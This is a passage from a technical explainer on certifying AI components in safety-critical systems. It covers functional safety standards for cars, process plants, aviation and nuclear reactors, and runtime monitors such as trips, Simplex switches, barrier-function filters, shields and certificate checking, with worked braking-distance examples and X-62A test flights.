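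Each element must be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself. In the D and QM combination, the braking therefore has to prevent the collision whatever the planner does. The manufacturer may use the planner but gets no credit for it. The argument covers only the stated requirement, so another element has to meet the requirement not to steer into oncoming traffic, and the braking system also needs a rating against unwanted braking.

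Independence is the hard condition to meet. Engineers have to analyse how both elements could fail together, either because a fault spreads from one to the other or because both failures have a common cause. A shared power supply, camera or design error can invalidate the split. The risk of shared design errors rules out some uses of the other combinations. For example, two copies of a pedestrian-detection network, each rated ASIL B, do not make an ASIL D function, because both miss the same pedestrian. Two different networks are little better if their developers trained them on the same images and nobody can show that they fail on different ones.

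IEC 61508 has a similar but stricter rule. It uses a scale from 1 to 4, called systematic capability, to rate how well an element's development guards against systematic faults. Two sufficiently independent elements with the same rating can together count as one grade higher, but adding more elements doesn't raise the grade further. An element without a rating contributes nothing. A process engineer therefore arrives at the same arrangement as the car's planner and brakes more directly, by leaving the optimiser out of the safety function and assigning the whole requirement to the trip.

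In civil aviation, the software standard DO-178C gives credit for a monitor but relaxes fewer of the requirements on the function it watches. Engineers assign each piece of software a level from A to E according to the worst consequence of its failure. A learned function that could put an aircraft into a catastrophic dive would need Level A without a monitor. If a monitor detects the wrong command and disconnects the function, the function needs only the level that matches the consequences of losing it. That might be Level D if the pilots can then fly the aircraft manually with little extra work.

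The credit has three requirements. The monitor must have the level of the most severe failure it protects against, here Level A. The engineers must show that it detects its intended faults under all necessary conditions. And the failure that makes the function dangerous must not disable the monitor or its protective mechanism. DO-178C also gives credit for partitioning, which keeps programs on one computer from interfering with each other. The software that enforces the partitions needs at least the level of the most critical program it separates.

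Even Level D of DO-178C has 26 objectives, compared with 71 at Level A. The Level D objectives include writing high-level requirements and showing that the program complies with them, which is awkward for a network used to avoid having to write such requirements. The objectives disappear only at Level E, where losing the function has no effect on safety. An AI planner in a car may therefore need only ordinary quality management under ISO 26262 if its monitor is strong enough, while the same planner in an aircraft must still meet the DO-178C objectives for the level set by the effect of losing it.

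F3269, a standard practice from the American standards organisation ASTM, describes the guarded arrangement. The 2017 version covered drones, and the 2021 revision extends it to aircraft systems in general under the name run-time assurance, which follows the pattern of Sha's Simplex architecture. The practice gives applicants a recognised structure for their argument but does not oblige a certification authority to accept the result.

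The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been more cautious about such credit. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA anticipated that applicants would not, for the time being, use learned components at the two highest assurance levels. It also advised against reducing the assurance level of items within AI-based systems. That advice is hard to reconcile with DO-178C, under which the purpose of a monitor is to allow a lower level for the function it monitors. An applicant who wants to rely on a monitor in Europe should therefore agree on the credit with EASA before committing to an architecture.

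In *GURU*, a paper on their company MSBAI's engineering software, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) cite nuclear, aviation and national-security sources that agree on the need for independent checks on AI. An applicant cannot cite most of these sources as requirements, although Grosvenor and colleagues say that guidance in these fields now requires such checks. They acknowledge later that the sources are a gap assessment, a proposed rule, a policy memorandum, concept papers, research literature and a process standard still in development, and do not form a single certification regime.

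### AI allowed inside with special assurance

The rules for putting AI inside the safety function are the newest and least settled. For industry, the central document will be ISO/IEC TS 22440, which the next edition of IEC 61508 refers to. It began as a single document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, but the committee deleted that project on 6 May 2024, and the work now has three parts. According to DIN, the German standards institute, Part 1 will contain requirements and Part 2 guidance. The project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which covers examples of application, shows that the comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

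Part 1 will cover three uses: AI within a safety-related function, a function without AI that keeps an AI-controlled system safe, and AI as a tool for designing, developing or verifying safety functions. Its requirements concern the properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures of each. A designer who keeps the optimiser out of the trip will still have to read it, because it will include requirements for the trip as a guard on the AI-controlled system. Part 1 is meant for use alongside an existing functional safety standard.

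If the third edition of IEC 61508 appears in early 2027, before TS 22440 is finished, the new edition will refer developers of Class II technology to requirements that are not yet final. They could work from the drafts and TR 5469, but the technical report contains no binding requirements, and a draft can change between the design and its assessment. Anyone starting such a project should agree with the assessor in writing on which version applies.

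EU machinery law allows a learned component to perform a safety function. Regulation 2023/1230 requires third-party assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have wholly or partly self-evolving behaviour. Machines with such systems built in also need third-party assessment, but it covers only those systems. Makers of many other hazardous machines may assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards, but makers of these products may not. A camera system that stops a press when it recognises a hand would need third-party assessment if its behaviour is self-evolving.

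The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. It obviously covers a model that keeps learning in service, but a machine-learning model that is trained in the factory and then frozen does not evolve in the ordinary sense. If the term covers only models that keep learning, the maker of a frozen hand detector could avoid a check that the maker of a continuously learning one cannot. The frozen detector is easier to test, but it also lacks a full specification. TR 5469 instead requires learning to end before deployment at every usage level except the one where AI has no effect on safety.

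ISO/PAS 8800 is dedicated to AI in road vehicles. ISO (2024) published it as a publicly available specification, which committees use when a full standard would take too long. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains how it fits with the older standards. ISO 26262 deals with hardware and software that break or contain mistakes. ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a camera that cannot detect a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 adds safety requirements for the AI system within the car, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* extends its scope to data quality, protective architecture and the evidence for the safety argument.

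*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already divided the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that existing standards do not provide this division for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions while a person remains ready to take over. Suppose a manufacturer accepts one collision with a pedestrian in 100 million hours, and the car meets one pedestrian in its path every hour. If every missed pedestrian led to a collision, the network could miss only one in 100 million. If braking or the pedestrian's own reaction prevented 99 percent of those collisions, the network could miss one in a million. By the test formula given earlier, demonstrating the first rate takes 300 million encounters and the second takes 3 million. ISO/PAS 8800 does not settle which rate applies.

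ISO has begun to turn the specification into a full standard. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, which will contain the general requirements, entered ISO's work programme on 7 October 2026. Later parts are to add requirements for particular methods such as machine learning. The scope covers vehicle-level risks from AI errors. Because the project is newly registered, it is years away from supporting an approval.

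Aviation is further along in formal rulemaking. EASA published its first proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and consulted on it until February 2026. Applicants cannot use the proposal as a means of compliance until EASA adopts it. Industry expects to use it alongside a process standard, numbered ARP6983 by the American body SAE and ED-324 by the European body EUROCAE. That standard was still in development when Grosvenor and colleagues described it in 2026.

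The NRC has no dedicated route for a learned component inside reactor protection. Grosvenor and colleagues report that in its 2024 gap assessment, the NRC expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles and lists opacity, rare inputs and changes in the input distribution among the ways AI can fail. Yet the NRC also anticipates autonomous operation in Part 57, the rule it proposed for microreactors in 2026. These positions are compatible if conventional protection guards an autonomous controller, but they conflict if a vendor removes the operators and also relies on a learned model to recognise an accident.

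### Whether a strict bar reduces risk

The case for strictness is that no accepted method exists for showing how reliable a learned safety function is. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a comment on TR 5469, calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications. Accepting such a component too early is dangerous because designers will take credit for risk reduction that it may not provide. Suppose a reactor needs its risk reduced by a factor of 1,000, and the owner claims a factor of 100 for a conventional trip and 10 for a learned detector. If the detector misses half of the demands that the trip misses, the real factor is 200. Accidents are then five times as frequent as the owner claimed, and in a plant with few demands nobody may find out for decades.

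Those who want looser rules point to functions that the current rules keep from being built. According to the proposal for TS 22440 published by BSI, existing standards do not comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes adoption difficult for industry. *Foreseeing the Impact* adds that AI in infrastructure could save energy and support other environmental goals. It expresses hope that the AI Act will allow such uses, but the Act cannot do that alone because it leaves the recommendations in IEC 61508 unchanged. Energy savings are also a weak argument for putting AI inside a safety function, because an optimiser outside the function can deliver them.

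A stronger complaint concerns hazards for which no conventional device exists. For example, forklift trucks in a warehouse might hit ten people a year, and a camera system that recognises people might stop the truck nine times out of ten. The camera would barely reach the lowest SIL, if anyone could prove even that, but it would cut accidents from ten a year to one. Whether an assessor rejects the camera or wants it installed immediately depends on whether they compare it with a proven trip or with no protection.

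Where a validated calculation is available, strict rules may reduce performance only slightly. Grosvenor and colleagues tested five methods of estimating the risk of collisions in orbit, and a learned model working under a validated physical calculation scored highest. However, they developed that arrangement themselves, and the result may not apply to places like warehouses, because people's movements don't follow well-known equations as orbits do.

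Much of the dispute disappears if the rules separate installing a function from taking credit for it. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 allows for this in a note to usage level C, which includes AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. The warehouse could therefore install the camera as an extra layer and keep its barriers, speed limits and separate walkways as if the camera did not exist. The owner would still have to check that drivers do not start to rely on it, and that sudden stops do not tip loads onto people. The manufacturer of a driverless car cannot use this compromise for every hazard. It has no conventional way to recognise a pedestrian in all conditions, so it has to take credit for learned perception under rules that are still largely in draft.

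## Choosing a monitor and setting the point where it takes over

Once the rules allow an AI component to run under a monitor, the designer has to decide what the monitor checks and how early it acts. Monitors take four main forms. An independent trip shuts the equipment down at a fixed limit. A Simplex switch hands control to a simpler, verified controller. A filter corrects the AI component's commands one by one. A certificate checker lets an action through only if the AI component supplies evidence that the action is safe. These forms differ in how much an engineer has to verify and how much performance the operator gives up, but all must act while the fallback can still prevent an accident.

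### Recoverable states

A state is recoverable if the fallback can still prevent the accident from there. A car ten metres from a wall and heading towards it at 30 m/s has not crashed, but its state is unrecoverable because no brake can stop it in time. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, warn that a monitor cannot check only whether the next state is safe, because machines have inertia and it may be too late to act by the time the check fails.

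*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes how designers of Simplex systems set the point where the verified controller takes over. They first define the safe states, which exclude outcomes such as collisions. Within these they find the smaller set from which the verified controller can always recover, and they put the switch at the edge of that set.

The same reasoning sets the limit of a reactor trip. Suppose the vessel becomes dangerous at 200 °C. After the feed stops, the material already inside can heat it by another 25 °C. The sensor may read 2 °C low, and the temperature can rise by 3 °C while the valve closes. The trip must therefore act at 170 °C.

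The allowance of 25 °C holds only for a certain amount of unreacted material. If the optimiser has run the reactor too cold, more material may have built up, and the reactor may no longer be recoverable from 170 °C. A thermometer alone can't detect this buildup. The simplest remedy is an interlock that stops the feed whenever the vessel is too cold for the reaction to keep up with it. This also closes the gap that the worst-output test found.

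### The takeover point for a car

In the driverless car example, the obstacle ahead is stationary and the fallback is emergency braking. The example assumes that the monitor's distance reading is accurate to within 2 m, since how the monitor gets that reading is a separate problem. It allows a total delay of 0.4 s for the wait for the next reading, the check itself, the signal to the brakes and the build-up of braking force. The engineer assumes that the AI planner gives its worst output, acceleration at 3 m/s², until the brakes act. The brakes then slow the car at 6 m/s².

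At 15 m/s the calculation has four steps:

1. During the delay the car covers 15 × 0.4 + ½ × 3 × 0.4² = 6.24 m.
2. Its speed rises to 15 + 3 × 0.4 = 16.2 m/s.
3. Braking from that speed takes 16.2² / (2 × 6) = 21.87 m.
4. With the sensing margin of 2 m, the total is 30.1 m.

The monitor must therefore act when the obstacle is about 30 m away. With perfect information and instant brakes, the car could stop from 15 m/s in 18.75 m. The delay, the planner's acceleration and the sensing error add the other 11 m.

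At 30 m/s the car covers 12.24 m during the delay, reaches 31.2 m/s and needs 81.12 m to brake, so the monitor must act at about 95 m. In general, for speed *v*, delay *t*, acceleration *a*, braking *b* and margin *m*, the takeover distance is:

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b* + *m*

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Takeover distance at 15 m/s | Takeover distance at 30 m/s |
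|---|---|---|
| As above | 30 m | 95 m |
| Planner holds its speed instead of accelerating | 27 m | 89 m |
| Delay of 0.8 s | 40 m | 114 m |
| Sensing margin of 5 m | 33 m | 98 m |
| Braking at 4 m/s² | 41 m | 136 m |
| Braking at 3 m/s² | 52 m | 176 m |

Braking deceleration matters most, especially at high speed, and it is the figure that depends on the weather. Suppose the engineer sets the monitor for 6 m/s², but a wet road allows only 4 m/s². At 30 m/s the monitor takes over at 95 m, as designed. If the sensing error has used up the margin, the car hits the obstacle at 18 m/s, or 65 km/h. Even if braking is only 10 percent weaker than assumed, at 5.4 m/s², the car hits at about 10 m/s. Small errors have large effects because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last part of its stopping distance.

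The safe choice is the weakest braking the car may encounter, but it reduces performance. Suppose the planner brakes gently at 3 m/s² from 30 m/s to stop 5 m short of the obstacle, so it starts braking 155 m away. A monitor set for 6 m/s² never interferes, but one set for 3 m/s² takes over at 176 m, before the planner has begun to brake.

Rain sensors and a few fixed braking figures, each low enough for its conditions, are easier to defend than a learned component that estimates the road's friction and adjusts the braking figure, which would bring AI back into the guard. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, examine a published proposal of this kind, in which a safe worst-case value replaces the estimate whenever the estimate is too uncertain. They object that the uncertainty figure also comes from the AI component, which may be confidently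 wrong. They consider the approach unlikely to be acceptable for critical functions in aviation, because it trades safety margin for performance.

The formula also implies a maximum speed for the car. If the sensors can reliably detect an obstacle only within 60 m, the monitor can guarantee a stop only up to about 23 m/s, or 83 km/h. Above that speed, the car may detect the obstacle too late to stop. The monitor therefore needs a speed limit as well as a braking rule.

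### Independent trips and interlocks

A trip needs only its own sensors and a fixed limit, so it can work without information about the AI component's inputs, its commands or how it computes them. The engineer has to verify the limit, the sensors, the logic and the valve or brake, and show that the AI component cannot interfere with any of them, all of which is conventional work for the reactor.

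An interlock also doesn't need to predict the behavior of whatever it restricts. Sha gives the example of an infusion pump that lets a patient request morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, who may press the button at any time, yet the system as a whole has to be safe. A timer that ignores the button until enough time has passed protects against overly frequent doses. It would protect equally well if a learned dosing program made the requests.

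Fenn and colleagues explain why monitoring the AI component itself is harder. If the monitor checks only the outputs, someone has to define which outputs are safe without reference to the inputs that led to them. If it checks the inputs, someone has to know in advance which inputs the AI component handles badly, and many monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned. A temperature trip avoids both difficulties because it responds to the vessel overheating, whatever mistake by the optimiser caused it.

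The drawback is that the trip acts late and bluntly. Its limit must leave enough room for the worst excursion, so the optimiser can never use the range between that limit and the real danger. If the reactor in the example gives its best yield at 175 °C, the plant has to do without that yield. Each intervention also stops production. Fenn and colleagues note that the equivalent pattern in aviation, in which a monitor disconnects a complex function, assumes that losing the function is less serious than a wrong output. This is true for the reactor, but not for an aircraft whose only flight controller has just switched off.

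### Switching to a verified controller

A Simplex switch keeps the equipment running by choosing between the AI component and a simple controller. At each step it reads the state of the equipment and lets the AI component's next command through only if the simple controller could still recover from the result. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. The engineer has to verify the simple controller, the boundary of the recoverable states and the switch. Sha adds that faults in the complex software, here the AI component, must not corrupt the simple controller, which must also run on time.

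F-16s carry a switch of this kind to protect human pilots. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the automatic ground collision avoidance system compares the aircraft's path with the terrain. When it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The system doesn't need to determine whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or wrong.

A weak verified controller can recover from fewer states, so the AI component has to stay further from the edge of the recoverable range. Finding that edge can also be difficult. According to Mehmood and colleagues, engineers can calculate both the controller and the switching rule directly if the equipment follows linear equations and the limits are also linear. No direct method exists for nonlinear equipment, which they say has prevented wider use of Simplex.

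In aviation, Fenn and colleagues read current development processes as letting the AI component drop no lower than Level C when the guard is at Level A. This is a smaller reduction than the Level D example under DO-178C suggested. They also doubt that anyone can show that the guard detects every failure of a neural network, which is required to get credit for a monitor. This is easier with a monitor on the aircraft's state, which only has to detect the dangerous consequences, but the engineer still has to show that it detects them in time.

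#### Checking the backup during operation

The Black-Box Simplex architecture, which Mehmood and colleagues propose, removes the need to verify the backup controller in advance. Instead, the monitor checks each backup plan before the equipment depends on it:

1. The AI component proposes its next command.
2. The backup controller adds a sequence of further commands that should bring the equipment to a lasting safe condition. For a car, these might steer it to the roadside and stop it.
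3. The monitor simulates the whole sequence, starting with the AI component's command.
4. If the sequence is safe, the monitor carries out the first command and stores the rest.
5. If the sequence is unsafe or the check takes too long, the monitor discards it and carries out the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

The monitor always holds a plan that has passed the check, and replaces it only with another that has passed. The equipment therefore stays safe even when both controllers fail, provided the first plan is safe and the monitor is correct. The AI component can regain control as soon as a new plan passes.

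Mehmood and colleagues tested this in simulation with groups of F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The backup controller used neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other. With the monitor, which required 1,500 feet of separation, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while the monitored group stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart. The monitor also interfered less: with four aircraft, the networks alone steered them needlessly far apart, to 5,342 feet, while the monitored aircraft passed at 1,600 feet and stayed much closer to their direct routes.

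These guarantees depend on how accurately the model represents the equipment. The aircraft simulations contained no wind or sensor error. If the model includes such uncertainty, the monitor has to calculate every state that the equipment might reach. For seven simple robots this took about two milliseconds on a laptop, but Mehmood and colleagues say it is currently intractable for large nonlinear systems. Even without uncertainty, simulation takes time. Their laptop simulated one aircraft 55 times faster than real time, so simulating a minute of flight for 15 aircraft, one after another, would take about 16 seconds. The controllers choose a new command every two seconds. A slow check doesn't endanger the aircraft, but they would spend much of the flight following stored plans.

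An assessor may also object to learned components in the backup, even though conventional code checks every sequence. The objection is weaker here than for an ordinary Simplex switch, because a correct monitor will still reject any unsafe plan, even if a bad network makes the backup useless.

#### Handing control back

In the traditional design, the verified backup controller keeps control once it has taken over. This is acceptable if takeovers are rare, but after a single false alarm the operator loses the AI component's performance for the rest of the mission. The Neural Simplex architecture returns control to the AI component when it is safe, and uses the rejected commands to retrain the network during operation. As Mehmood and colleagues point out, engineers still have to verify the backup controller beforehand.

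The monitor should return control at a point further from the danger than where it takes over. If the car's monitor takes over at 30 m and returns control at 31 m, the two controllers may alternate several times a second. Returning control at 45 m, or only after the obstacle has gone, avoids this. Doing so doesn't stop an AI component from making the same unsafe proposal again, which counts as another demand on the guard.

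### Filters that change commands as little as possible

A filter reads the state and the AI component's command. It passes a safe command unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe command. The AI component keeps partial control near a limit, so this form of monitor usually reduces performance the least.

#### Shields

Shields suit equipment with distinct states, such as valves that are either open or closed. The engineer writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. One rule might be that the feed valve stays closed until coolant has flowed for ten seconds. A program then takes a model of the plant and removes every state that breaks a rule. Next, it removes every state from which a disturbance could force the plant into a removed state, whatever the controller does. It repeats this second step until there are no more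 states to remove. The remaining states are the recoverable states. During operation, the shield blocks any action that could lead outside them and substitutes a permitted one.

The engineer has to verify the rules, the model, and either the program that produces the table of permitted actions or the table itself. The method gives strong guarantees for small systems, but the number of states grows quickly with the size of the system. Twenty valves have more than a million combinations of positions, before the model includes any temperatures or timers.

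#### Control barrier functions

For quantities that change smoothly, such as speed or altitude, engineers use control barrier functions. They define a number *h* that measures how much room is left before the limit. It is positive inside the limit and zero at the edge. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy this condition:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

The left side is the rate at which the remaining room changes. The condition limits how fast the room may shrink, in proportion to how much is left. The equipment can therefore move quickly when it is far from the limit, but it must slow down as it gets close and may not go past the limit. The engineer chooses the constant α. A large value lets the equipment come close before the filter reacts, and a small value makes the filter react earlier and more gently.

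In the car, *h* can be the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop at full braking. At 15 m/s with braking at 6 m/s², the stopping distance is 18.75 m. With α set to 1 per second, and leaving out delay and sensing error, the filter imposes these limits on the planner at that speed:

| Distance to obstacle | Room left (*h*) | What the planner may do |
|---|---|---|
| 41.25 m | 22.5 m | Accelerate at up to 3 m/s² |
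| 33.75 m | 15 m | Hold its speed |
| 26.25 m | 7.5 m | Brake at 3 m/s² or harder |
| 18.75 m | 0 m | Brake at the full 6 m/s² |

A trip would leave the planner's commands unchanged until the last moment and then brake fully. The filter begins earlier, but the passengers may hardly notice it. *h* has to include the stopping distance, because if it were only the distance to the obstacle, the filter could require more deceleration than the brakes can deliver.

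Most barrier-function filters find the closest permitted command by solving a small optimisation problem at every step. Mehmood and colleagues warn that this problem may have no solution, which leaves the equipment without a safe command. The engineer must therefore verify that a permitted command always exists within the limits of the brakes or control surfaces. Every command also passes through the filter, so a fault in it can spoil good commands.

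Guardrails, a filter for aircraft by Singletary and colleagues, works without the optimisation. It predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a prepared escape manoeuvre now, and finds the smallest safety margin along the predicted path. It then uses that margin to blend the pilot's command with the escape command. The pilot has nearly full control when the margin is large, and the escape command's share rises to 100 percent as the margin shrinks to zero. The prediction requires a model of the aircraft, and their model treats it as a single point and ignores wind.

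### Checking evidence that the AI supplies

Trips, switches and filters all need trustworthy information about the hazard, which is much harder to get for a car than for a reactor. Jackson and colleagues say a monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent accidents across a wide range of conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor for a car cannot meet all three requirements.

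Snow can make it hard to set a monitor's threshold. A laser scanner, or lidar, measures the distance to thousands of points around the car, and some of its pulses bounce off snowflakes. Suppose a simple monitor brakes when a certain share of the points is too close. If the threshold is 90 percent, the monitor ignores the snow but also misses a motorcycle. If it is 10 percent, the car brakes for snow on an empty road, and the monitor may still miss a motorcycle that covers fewer than 10 percent of the points.

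Their solution, Certified Control, rests on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, just as Sha's wrapper checks a sorted list more easily than it could sort one. The AI component has to find the evidence, and the monitor only checks it:

1. The AI component proposes an action, such as driving on at the current speed.
2. It selects sensor readings that show the action to be safe and leaves out those it attributes to snow. The readings carry a digital signature from the sensor, so the AI component can't invent or alter them.
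3. It sends the action and the readings to the monitor as a certificate.
4. The monitor checks that every point lies beyond the stopping distance, that the points span the whole lane, and that the gaps between them are small enough.
5. If any check fails, the monitor blocks the action and the fallback takes over.

Each reading is physical evidence that nothing stands between the scanner and the point it measured. If the points are close together, no obstacle larger than the gaps can be nearer than the stopping distance. The AI component may mistake points from a fallen branch for snow and discard them, but this leaves a hole in the certificate, so the monitor rejects the certificate.

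Jackson and colleagues built this for a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor accepted certificates when only confetti was in the way and rejected them when the controller had wrongly removed a cable. The monitor needed 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller, which didn't even use machine learning. The researchers proved by hand that the monitor's code meets its specification. They also used an automatic prover to check, for up to 100 points in a row, the geometrical argument that no large obstacle can hide between the points.

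The experiment shows that the check can be small, but it falls well short of a road test. The model car was treated as always travelling at its top speed, and it did not yet have the digital signatures. The certificate can't rule out a tall, thin pole, and it doesn't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. It also doesn't establish where the lane is. Jackson and colleagues designed a separate certificate for that, but have not verified its code.

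The scanner must also be fine enough to detect a car at the takeover distance. If its rows are two degrees apart, they are about 1 m apart at a distance of 30 m and 3.3 m apart at 95 m, the takeover distance at 30 m/s. A car 1.5 m tall could therefore fit between two rows. The engineer has to use a finer scanner or lower the speed, because loosening the limit on gaps would let the check accept scans that could miss a car.

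The loss of performance depends on the AI component, since a bug that makes it produce poor certificates will stop the car on an empty road. Jackson and colleagues consider this reasonable in general, but admit that it is a problem when the intervention is itself risky, such as hard braking on a motorway. The architecture also requires an AI component that can supply its evidence. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no natural way to produce a certificate.

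### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The US Air Force has flown learned controllers under a switching monitor on a full-size fighter. The Air Force Test Pilot School's X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports that AI agents flew it in 12 tests in December 2022. Some fought simulated opponents at close range, and others engaged them from beyond visual range. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the close-combat programme had made 21 flights by September 2023, including the first dogfights between an AI-controlled aircraft and a crewed F-16.

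The aircraft's "safety trips" date from the late 1990s, long before the AI agents, and monitor more than 200 limits. According to The Air Current, when the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. The trips work like a Simplex switch, because control passes to the ordinary F-16 flight controls and the aircraft keeps flying. The school's research director, Chris Cotting, told Breaking Defense in *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI* (2023) that the simulation and autonomy computers are completely independent of those controls. The Air Force upgraded both computers in 2022, then tested that the disconnection still worked before it let AI agents fly.

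Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that the team deliberately left the trips unchanged for the AI flights. He rated every test as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal flight in an F-16. He also said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. The limits therefore have to leave room for the recovery, just as the car's takeover distance includes the time before the brakes act.

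The separation let the engineers change the AI quickly. Edwards AFB reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights. An official in the December 2022 programme said the trips let the team update an agent and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness or safety issues. Conventional approval of each version would have taken far longer.

The flights are good evidence that the arrangement is practical, but much weaker evidence of how reliable it is. By the test formula, 21 flights without an accident would show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about one flight in seven ends in an accident. Confidence in the flights' safety came from the trips' long record and from the safety pilot, who could also disconnect the AI at any time. Only three people were qualified for that role in late 2022. An uncrewed aircraft would need an automatic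 replacement for everything the pilot did after a trip.

In September 2024 Singletary and colleagues tested a filter called Guardrails on the same aircraft, the X-62A, in five flights with 14 test points. A human pilot, not an AI agent, flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test the filter kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot pushed towards each limit in turn. In another it limited the acceleration the pilot could demand to between 0.2 and 4 g. The measured acceleration still exceeded the limit by fractions of a g, although no overshoot was possible in the simplified model. The excess was harmless here, but it shows why a designer should set the filter's limit inside the real one.

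So far, the evidence for using such filters on learned pilots comes mainly from simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports a filter that kept a neural network within its limits in a detailed model of the X-62A. Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reports that in April 2026 the Test Pilot School used the real aircraft to test new constraints meant to keep AI agents within limits set by the operator. In a parallel campaign, an AI agent used a live infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts over eight flights.

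Learned pilots are also starting to fly aircraft other than the X-62A. In July 2026 DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced that an AI agent, under human supervision, was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet. The X-62A's record of trips doesn't automatically carry over to converted aircraft because their hardware is different.

### Matching the monitor to the system

The choice of monitor depends mainly on whether the equipment can simply stop. If it can, and a conventional sensor can measure the danger, an independent trip is the best starting point because it leaves the least to verify. The reactor needs a trip against overheating and an interlock against feeding a cold vessel. A filter or a more sophisticated switch would be worth the extra complexity only if it improved production enough.

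Aircraft and other equipment that must keep operating need a switch or a filter. A switch is better when a proven controller already exists, as it did on the X-62A. Black-Box Simplex is useful when the best backup is too complex to verify but engineers have an accurate model and enough computing time. A filter suits equipment that often works close to its limits, such as a robot arm that would otherwise stop every few minutes. For batch plants, railway signals and other systems with distinct steps, a shield can enforce the correct order. Researchers still treat these methods as alternatives for the same role. For example, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer with either shielding or switching for vehicles and robots that use large language models and similar systems.

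Designers can also combine the forms. Singletary and colleagues intended their acceleration limit to prevent both pilot discomfort and safety trips. Similarly, a filter on the reactor's optimiser could hold the temperature below the trip's limit, so that the trip acts less often. If the filter runs on the optimiser's own computer, the designer should treat it as a way to avoid shutdowns and base the safety argument on the trip.

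The car needs more than one form of monitor. A braking monitor can cover stationary obstacles at the distances calculated above. To stop the planner from steering into oncoming traffic, a monitor has to check the whole manoeuvre, as in Black-Box Simplex, and it needs reliable information about the other vehicles. Certificates can supply some of that information, most easily at low speed. A delivery robot travelling at 5 m/s, with the same delay and brakes as the car, needs only 7.4 m of clear path. At that distance, the rows of the two-degree scanner are 26 cm apart, which is close enough to detect a standing child.

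## Giving the monitor reliable information about its surroundings

A monitor checks each proposed action against a description of the surroundings. If that description omits a pedestrian, even a perfectly verified monitor will let a driverless car hit them. Some monitors can use simple measurements, such as a reactor's temperature or a laser scan showing that a few metres of a delivery robot's path are clear. Much of what a driverless car has to avoid is harder to measure, so the description usually comes from neural networks that interpret camera, radar and laser data. The monitor then depends on the same kind of component it is meant to guard against.

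Bloomfield and Rushby divide the description of a car's surroundings into two parts. The local model contains what is around the car now, such as the road layout, traffic signs and other road users. The domain model describes how road users move, including braking distances, tyre friction and human reaction times. Engineers can write and verify a domain model for a guard, because much of it is physics, such as the stopping-distance formula. The local model is harder to get right. The standard Simplex design doesn't solve this problem because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, it adds a second controller but no second perception system. The safety argument must then show that the original perception software is correct, although nobody has a specification to check it against.

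### Assured and unassured guards

Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guard uses no AI to perceive or act and engineers can verify the guard conventionally. They call the system "unassuredly guarded" if the guard depends on AI, usually for perception.

An assured guard can keep an unmanned aircraft inside a fixed block of airspace, called a geofence. AI flies the aircraft while a conventional navigation system tracks its position. If the aircraft is about to leave the block, a conventional guidance system takes over. The guard only has to compare a position with a boundary, so it doesn't need to recognise anything. The assurance covers only the hazard of leaving the airspace, so the guard would not prevent a collision with another aircraft inside the block.

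Engineers can prove that a self-driving car's monitor applies its rules about distance and speed correctly, but the monitor as a whole usually isn't assured, because it gets the positions of pedestrians and other vehicles from learned perception.

Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing what the system has to do. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus that no longer needs sophisticated AI perception because it runs on its own isolated track instead of a shared road. This approach is worth considering before the methods below, although such a bus can't serve ordinary streets.

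### A laser detector with known limits

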